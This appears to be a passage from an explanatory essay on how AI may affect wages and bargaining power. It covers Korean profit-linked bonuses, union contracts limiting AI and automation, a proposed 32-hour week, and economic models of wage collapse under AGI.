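Samsung plans to pay the special bonus in late March or early April 2027, after a shareholder vote (Jie 2026, *Samsung Electronics to pay chip division special bonus in spring 2027*). SK Hynix has promised to pay in cash if its shareholders refuse to approve the shares, but Samsung has announced no such fallback.

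Opponents of profit-linked bonuses say profit belongs to shareholders, who bear the losses. South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, opposes tying bonuses to operating profit, and the government is considering a law that would require shareholders to approve such plans. President Lee Jae Myung has said disputes over these bonuses should not count as labor disputes. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, one of the country's two main federations, replied that negotiating "how the fruits of their labor should be shared" is among a union's most basic tasks (Nam, 2026, *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*). If the president's view becomes law, unions could still bargain over wages but could not legally strike for a percentage of profit.

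Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, objected more specifically that Korean workers are hard to fire and so share the gains of good years without bearing the losses of bad ones. This is partly true of Samsung, where some staff went without bonuses in the last downturn but kept their salaries. It is less true of SK Hynix, where workers agreed in September 2026 to let the company defer part of their wages in years when it loses money. In return, the company covers any fall in the value of their bonus shares up to the first day they can sell them, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "60여 차례 설명회 끝 타결…함께 머리 맞대고 헤쳐 나갈 것"*. Members had rejected an earlier version of the deal by 25 votes out of about 15,000.

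The deal has also divided Samsung's workers. The largest union had shrunk to 53,595 members by December 2026, while a rival based mainly in the consumer division had 31,235. A court refused the rival's request to suspend the agreement. Another union then voted not to ratify the bonus clause and said it would go to court, and all its chip division delegates resigned, according to 박 (2026), *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효*.

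Other Korean unions have asked for similar terms. Workers at Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging service, struck for the first time in June 2026, demanding up to 15 percent of operating profit. But so far the two agreements cover about 113,000 people, fewer than one in 200 South Korean workers.

### Contracts about the technology itself

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and the contract that ended the strike restricted how studios could use AI. A studio could not require a writer to use it. If a studio gave a writer an AI-generated script to improve, it had to disclose that, and it could not count the script as an earlier writer's draft, which would have reduced the writer's fee and credit. Actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves. When a studio used a copy of an actor it had hired for a film, it had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise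 have worked.

These terms keep a studio from saving money at the expense of the writer or actor concerned. They give no one a share of the savings when AI makes sets, editing or visual effects cheaper, and they do nothing for a writer who isn't hired. Studios had only to notify the union and negotiate over AI-generated characters that don't copy a particular actor.

After a three-day strike in October 2024, employers agreed to raise pay for dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts by 62 percent over six years. The rest of the contract, settled in January 2025, kept out fully automated equipment and allowed semi-automated machines only with job guarantees for union members. The raise gave workers a share of what ports and shipping lines were earning, but not of savings from automation, which the union was trying to limit.

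Hyundai's Korean union has asked for a veto over robots in the company's factories, saying that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement". Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. The union also wanted up to 30 percent of profit for bonuses, and its members held a three-day partial strike in July 2026. These demands were not yet in a contract at that point, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). The same article describes Australian dockworkers who want a shorter week on full pay, one of the few cases of a union asking for efficiency gains in the form of free time.

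A union that keeps a machine out gives up any share of the gains from it. Suppose a robot does the work of two people who cost $80,000 a year each, and the robot costs $60,000 a year. It saves the company $100,000 a year. A ban keeps both jobs but leaves no saving to share. If the union lets the robot in and wins the entire saving, each displaced worker can get $50,000 a year. That leaves them as well off as before only if they find other work paying at least $30,000 a year. Few unions could win the entire saving, so how displaced workers fare depends heavily on what other jobs they can get.

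In 1960, the longshore union on the American West Coast gave employers much more freedom to mechanize. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay. The deal is a useful precedent because the union's members got a share of the gain in exchange for giving up their power to obstruct. But the fund paid people who already had jobs on the docks and did nothing for the young people the ports would have hired later. Potential young hires are also the group most likely to be losing out to AI now.

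### American unions disagree about AI

The building trades have good reasons to welcome AI, since electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers build data centers. Their unions have generally supported new data centers. Members gain from a shortage of skilled labor as well as from union contracts, but the work on each site ends when the building is finished.

The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have campaigned for laws that would require a human in heavy self-driving trucks. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Actors, writers and call center workers have also sought limits on how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, includes unions whose members are building the data centers and unions whose members may compete with the AI that runs in them. These unions can more easily agree that workers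 should have a say over AI than agree on how much AI there should be.

### A 32-hour week by law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in September 2026. Sanders has argued for years that workers should receive gains from technology as free time. His 2024 version would have lowered the weekly overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 over four years and barred employers from cutting weekly pay to offset the change.

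A worker who earns $1,000 for 40 hours and keeps the same pay for 32 goes from $25 an hour to $31.25. An employer who still needed 40 hours would pay time and a half for the other eight, or $375, bringing the week's pay to $1,375. To get the same output in 32 hours, the worker would have to produce 25 percent more an hour, which over four years means growth of 5.7 percent a year. At 2 percent annual productivity growth, it would take about eleven years, and any raise beyond inflation in that time would increase employers' costs per unit of output.

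The shorter week itself might provide part of the increase, but by Cette and colleagues' estimate, a 20 percent cut in hours would provide less than half of what the employer needs. Supporters can answer that AI may raise productivity much faster than 2 percent a year, and that the American standard has been 40 hours since 1940 even though productivity has grown enormously since then. If they are right about AI, the cost objection weakens each year, and a slower schedule tied to actual productivity growth would address much of it.

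The bill's coverage is a more serious problem, because federal overtime rules exempt many salaried managers, professionals and programmers, who do much of the work that chatbots can speed up. A lower overtime threshold would not entitle them to a shorter week, but it would raise costs for restaurants and nursing homes, where AI saves less time so far. The law also might not create jobs for others, since the European cuts in working hours that mostly kept monthly pay intact did not measurably raise employment.

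### Strengthening bargaining in general

The Economic Policy Institute would rather increase workers' bargaining power in general than write rules for AI. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, writing for the institute in 2024, argued that technology threatens workers mainly when employers hold too much power over them. They favor low unemployment, higher minimum wages and laws that make it easier to form unions.

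The institute also supports the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, which the House passed in 2020 and 2021 but the Senate did not. The bill would fine employers who fire workers for organizing, ban the permanent replacement of strikers, and require arbitration if the union and employer can't agree on a first contract. In the bargaining model described earlier, the ban on replacements would matter most, because workers got nothing from better machines if the employer could easily replace them.

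Employers object that an arbitrator who doesn't have to run the business could impose costs it can't afford. They also object that the act would let unions collect fees from workers who don't want to join, even in states that forbid such fees. Supporters reply that without arbitration an employer can delay a first contract until the union loses support.

Even if the act passed, unions would need years to grow, because they now represent only about 6 or 7 percent of private-sector employees. Low unemployment could help workers sooner, but in 2026 it was not enough to raise real pay. The institute's approach helps least where AI has already replaced the work. A freelance illustrator who loses clients to an image generator has no employer to bargain with and gains little from stronger unions elsewhere.

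## Whether markets or bargaining would still work if AI can replace workers

In the past, employers raised pay or shortened hours because they needed people, whether they were competing for staff or trying to end a strike. On a third view of AI, neither pressure would work once machines could do the same jobs for less, because firms would stop bidding against each other for workers and could keep running through a strike. Past automation is only a partial test of this view. When power looms replaced Britain's handloom weavers, other employers still needed people, and wages in general eventually rose.

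### Machines take tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a list of tasks that firms give to people or machines. For example, a firm that handles claims for insurance companies might employ 100 clerks to read claims and 100 adjusters to settle them, all at $20 an hour, for a total of $4,000 an hour in wages. The firm then buys software that can read claims.

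If the software does an hour of a clerk's work for $2, the clerks lose their jobs and the firm's costs fall to $2,200. If competition then lowers the firm's prices in proportion and its customers spend the same total as before, the firm handles 82 percent more claims and needs 182 adjusters, so it employs only 18 fewer people than before.

If the software costs $19 instead, costs fall only to $3,900. The firm handles less than 3 percent more claims and needs 103 adjusters, 97 fewer than before. If many firms buy machines like this, wages can fall while the economy grows. A machine that is slightly cheaper than a person is therefore worse for workers than one that is much cheaper, as long as there is other work that only people can do.

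New kinds of work can make up for the loss. The firm might, for example, hire people to hear appeals against the software's decisions. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks that people do better than machines always raise demand for labor. They estimate that American employment grew more slowly in recent decades partly because automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks appeared more slowly and productivity grew more slowly.

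AI could interrupt this process at two points. If software also settled claims, the firm would not need to hire more people as business grew. If software could hear appeals, it would do the new tasks as soon as they appeared.

### A ceiling on pay, and on what a strike can win

Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and AI can do it equally well for $26 of computing. No employer would pay a person more than $26 an hour to do it, just as the price of a harvester limited what a farmer would pay farmhands. If the AI's cost then fell 13-fold, the limit would drop to $2 an hour. Few people would do the task for that, so most workers would look for other work, and their pay would depend on what they found.

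The dollar figures are only illustrative. The 13-fold rate comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI that estimates how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of math, science and games falls each year. They call such tests an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The fall also slows to 4.7-fold a year two years after a model first reaches a score. At that rate, the ceiling would fall from $26 to about $5.50 in a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about 3-fold a year on one set of math problems to more than 24-fold on another.

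Using AI to do a job also costs more than the computing. If someone on $30 an hour needs ten minutes to check each hour's worth of AI work, checking adds $5. If computing costs fall 13-fold, from $26 to $2, the total falls only from $31 to $7. And if the work isn't good enough, AI doesn't cap wages at any price. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own office tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*).

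The same costs limit what a union can win, because a firm loses less from a strike when AI can do the strikers' work. In the earlier bargaining example, a strike that stopped all production won each worker $1,100 a week. Now suppose AI can do the work for $26 an hour, or $1,040 a week per worker. The employer still produces $1,600 per worker during the strike and keeps $560 of it. The job is worth doing only for $600 a week or more, counting the worker's effort and what he or she could live on without it. Settling therefore gains the two sides $440 a week in total, and an even split gives the worker a wage of $820. If the AI costs $2 an hour, or $80 a week, no wage suits both sides.

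Partial automation could instead give the remaining workers more bargaining power. If a warehouse needed only three people to keep its robots running, those three could shut it down by walking out. They would keep that power only until the company automated their jobs too, or trained replacements from among the many people looking for work.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do every task people can. They assume that the economy needs many small tasks that can't easily stand in for one another, and that machines take over the simplest first. All workers are alike, and employers pay them what they add to output. Because the model has no unions and no employer with the power to hold pay down, any fall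 in wages comes from competition.

Their formula becomes simple for an economy with four units of machinery per worker. If machines can do a share *s* of all tasks, and tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of one half), output per worker is 1 / (*s*²/4 + (1 − *s*)²). The wage is the square of output times (1 − *s*). Setting both to 100 at the start gives:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
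|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 40% | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| 60% | 400 | 256 | 64% |
| 80% | 500 | 100 | 20% |

Workers gain at first, because machines do the simple tasks in large quantities and output then depends on the people doing the rest. But as machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the remaining tasks have as much labor as the automated ones have machinery, so an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine. The wage falls by more than half from its peak, although output is still rising.

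Investment, by contrast, raises the wage. With ten units of machinery per worker instead of four, the wage at 80 percent would be about 370. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. It resembles Allen's account of early industrial Britain, in which wages lagged until investment caught up.

They simulated four cases:

| Case | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
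| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | grow about 2% a year, nearly as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst | many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

Under the paper's assumptions, the collapse leaves wages about 64 percent below where they started. In the baseline case, output then grows 18 percent a year, and almost all of that growth goes to owners of capital.

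The burst case shows that wages can collapse even if AI never learns to do everything. The business-as-usual case is more reassuring, but it depends on assumptions about investment and scarce resources. By the model's long-run formula, if some tasks always remain for workers, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9 percent. But households in the model end up investing 56 percent of output, compared with about 11 percent in Britain in the 1830s. With less investment, slower automation would be enough to make wages collapse. If the model also includes something nobody can produce more of, such as a mineral, and it receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

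### Paid what the computing would cost

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models a future economy in which AI could do any job given enough computing power. He assumes that computing power grows without limit and that competitive markets pay workers and computer owners what their labor or computers add to output.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or doing science, and supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and customer support. Growth can't continue without more bottleneck work unless that work becomes infinitely valuable, but it can continue without more supplementary work. He proves that AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

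Either way, the computing needed to replace workers limits their pay. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of goods, an hour of the accountant's time is worth $30 to the economy. This limit doesn't fall to zero, because computing power always has other uses, but it doesn't rise as the economy grows, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero.

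Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they must earn at least that much in the market.

The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power, while Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do 61 percent of tasks and raise workers' pay. In the first table, the wage at 80 percent automation is the same as at zero, so it meets Restrepo's guarantee even though workers have lost everything they gained in between. The guarantee therefore offers little protection to workers today, who already use a great deal of machinery.

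The argument also applies only to workers as a whole, so some could lose while others gain. It fails if production needs other scarce resources, because a zone without AI would have to compete with data centers for land and energy. Restrepo thinks this competition would do limited harm, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. But renters who own no land could still be worse off if land became expensive.

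The path to this economy depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though some workers' pay falls for a time. If the obstacle is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can replace workers at once, and their pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task they could do. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers, or the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Capacity has grown since those estimates, but if AI needed as much computing power as a brain, there would still be far too little to replace billions of workers. If AI needed much less, the sudden drops in pay would come sooner.

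### Why people might stay valuable

Some economists expect work that AI can't do to become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. The first rows of the table show how this could happen, with wages more than doubling while machines take over 60 percent of tasks. This effect breaks down when too many workers crowd into too few tasks, so the outcome depends on how much work AI can't do and how many people can learn to do it.

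Demand could also shift toward services that people want a person to provide. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers earn 60 of it. AI raises output to 1,000, and people spend a tenth of their income on human services. Workers now earn 100, even though their share has fallen to 10 percent. If people keep spending the same share on human services, workers' pay grows as fast as the economy.

Restrepo rules this out by assuming that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it wasn't human. His argument is persuasive for medicine, but less so for weddings or live music, where the person is much of what people are paying for. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. Enough of these jobs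 could keep wages growing, though laws would probably have to protect many of them.

Slow adoption may also give workers time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will take much longer to change how they work. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

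In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation gives investment time to catch up, so delay could keep wages growing instead of only postponing a wage collapse. How long the delay would last is uncertain, because new companies built around AI have no existing workforce to reorganize and could take customers from firms that adapt slowly. Kapoor and colleagues also don't want delay for its own sake, because they think making the status quo a goal gets in the way of useful technology.

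### Votes, taxes and ownership

People could still vote for a share of output even if no employer needed them. In Korinek and Suh's baseline case, workers lose wages equal to about 42 percent of the economy's initial output. Replacing those wages would take 21 percent of output if output had doubled by then, but about 4 percent after tenfold growth, which takes about thirteen years at 18 percent a year, so the early years would be the hardest to pay for.

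Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, so if AI replaced workers, they would have to tax profits, computing power or spending instead. Data centers can move to countries with lower taxes, which might force governments to coordinate. Restrepo suggests using the gains from AI to pay everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land and sharing its returns.

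Wide ownership of capital could do the same without relying on a yearly vote. A government could put shares in AI companies into a public fund that paid every citizen a dividend. Norway has built a public fund from its oil, worth more than $300,000 per person. Unions could also bargain for shares, as Samsung's chip workers have, but only while employers need their members. People without jobs would get nothing from such deals. A public fund also needs voters to protect it, because a later government could spend the money or stop paying the dividend.

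Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine think workers' political power would weaken along with their bargaining power. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that rely on oil or minerals. A government that collects most of its revenue from oil has less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, because it doesn't depend on taxing their work. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to treat people the same way. On this view, people might keep the vote while those in power no longer had much reason to listen to them.

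Doubts about the resource curse weaken the analogy. The economist Paul Krugman calls the curse a "familiar though controversial proposition". The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman built up its public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea a small elite kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand births in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on their people when they fear a revolt.

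This supports one part of the worry, since AI could help a government watch its opponents and put down a revolt. But Norway avoided the resource curse without the threat of revolt. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, which suggests countries would do better to strengthen their institutions before AI replaces much work.

Critics also doubt that governments could run without people. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that AGI would not bring a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, officials and soldiers would keep some power to refuse orders. Retired people also have political influence even though employers don't need their work, and they win large pensions by voting. But today's pensions depend on taxing workers, so they don't show that voters would keep their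 influence if nobody worked.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. These would give ordinary people a say that doesn't depend on their jobs or money, but only if the government had to follow the assemblies' decisions.

### What would show which case we are in

Rising wages wouldn't disprove the third view, because in Korinek and Suh's model they rise until machines can do most tasks and then fall quickly. A falling labor share wouldn't prove it either, since in the table it falls to 64 percent while wages are still growing. Other observations would distinguish the cases better:

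| What to look at | If employers still need workers | If AI can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for work AI does well, when vacancies are plentiful | rises as firms compete for staff | stays close to the full cost of using AI |
| A long strike at a firm that uses AI heavily | output falls sharply | output hardly changes |
| People who lose jobs to AI | find new work at similar pay | crowd into other jobs and push pay down there |
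| New kinds of jobs | go mostly to people | go mostly to AI within a few years |

Each of these has other possible causes. A recession would also push displaced workers into worse jobs, so researchers would have to compare places where employers were hiring at the same rate. A temporary collapse in wages would also be hard to tell from a permanent one. In the simulations, wages fall in much the same way at first whether AI is about to do everything or will leave a long tail of work for people. In the second case, they take about nine years to start recovering. A government that waited to find out whether the collapse was permanent would have to support people in the meantime.

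The cost of completing work with AI would give an earlier warning than wages. Epoch AI has made a start by testing models on its own office tasks. Repeating the test with each new generation of models, across many occupations, and including the cost of checking and correcting the work would show how close AI is to setting a ceiling on people's pay, and in which jobs.
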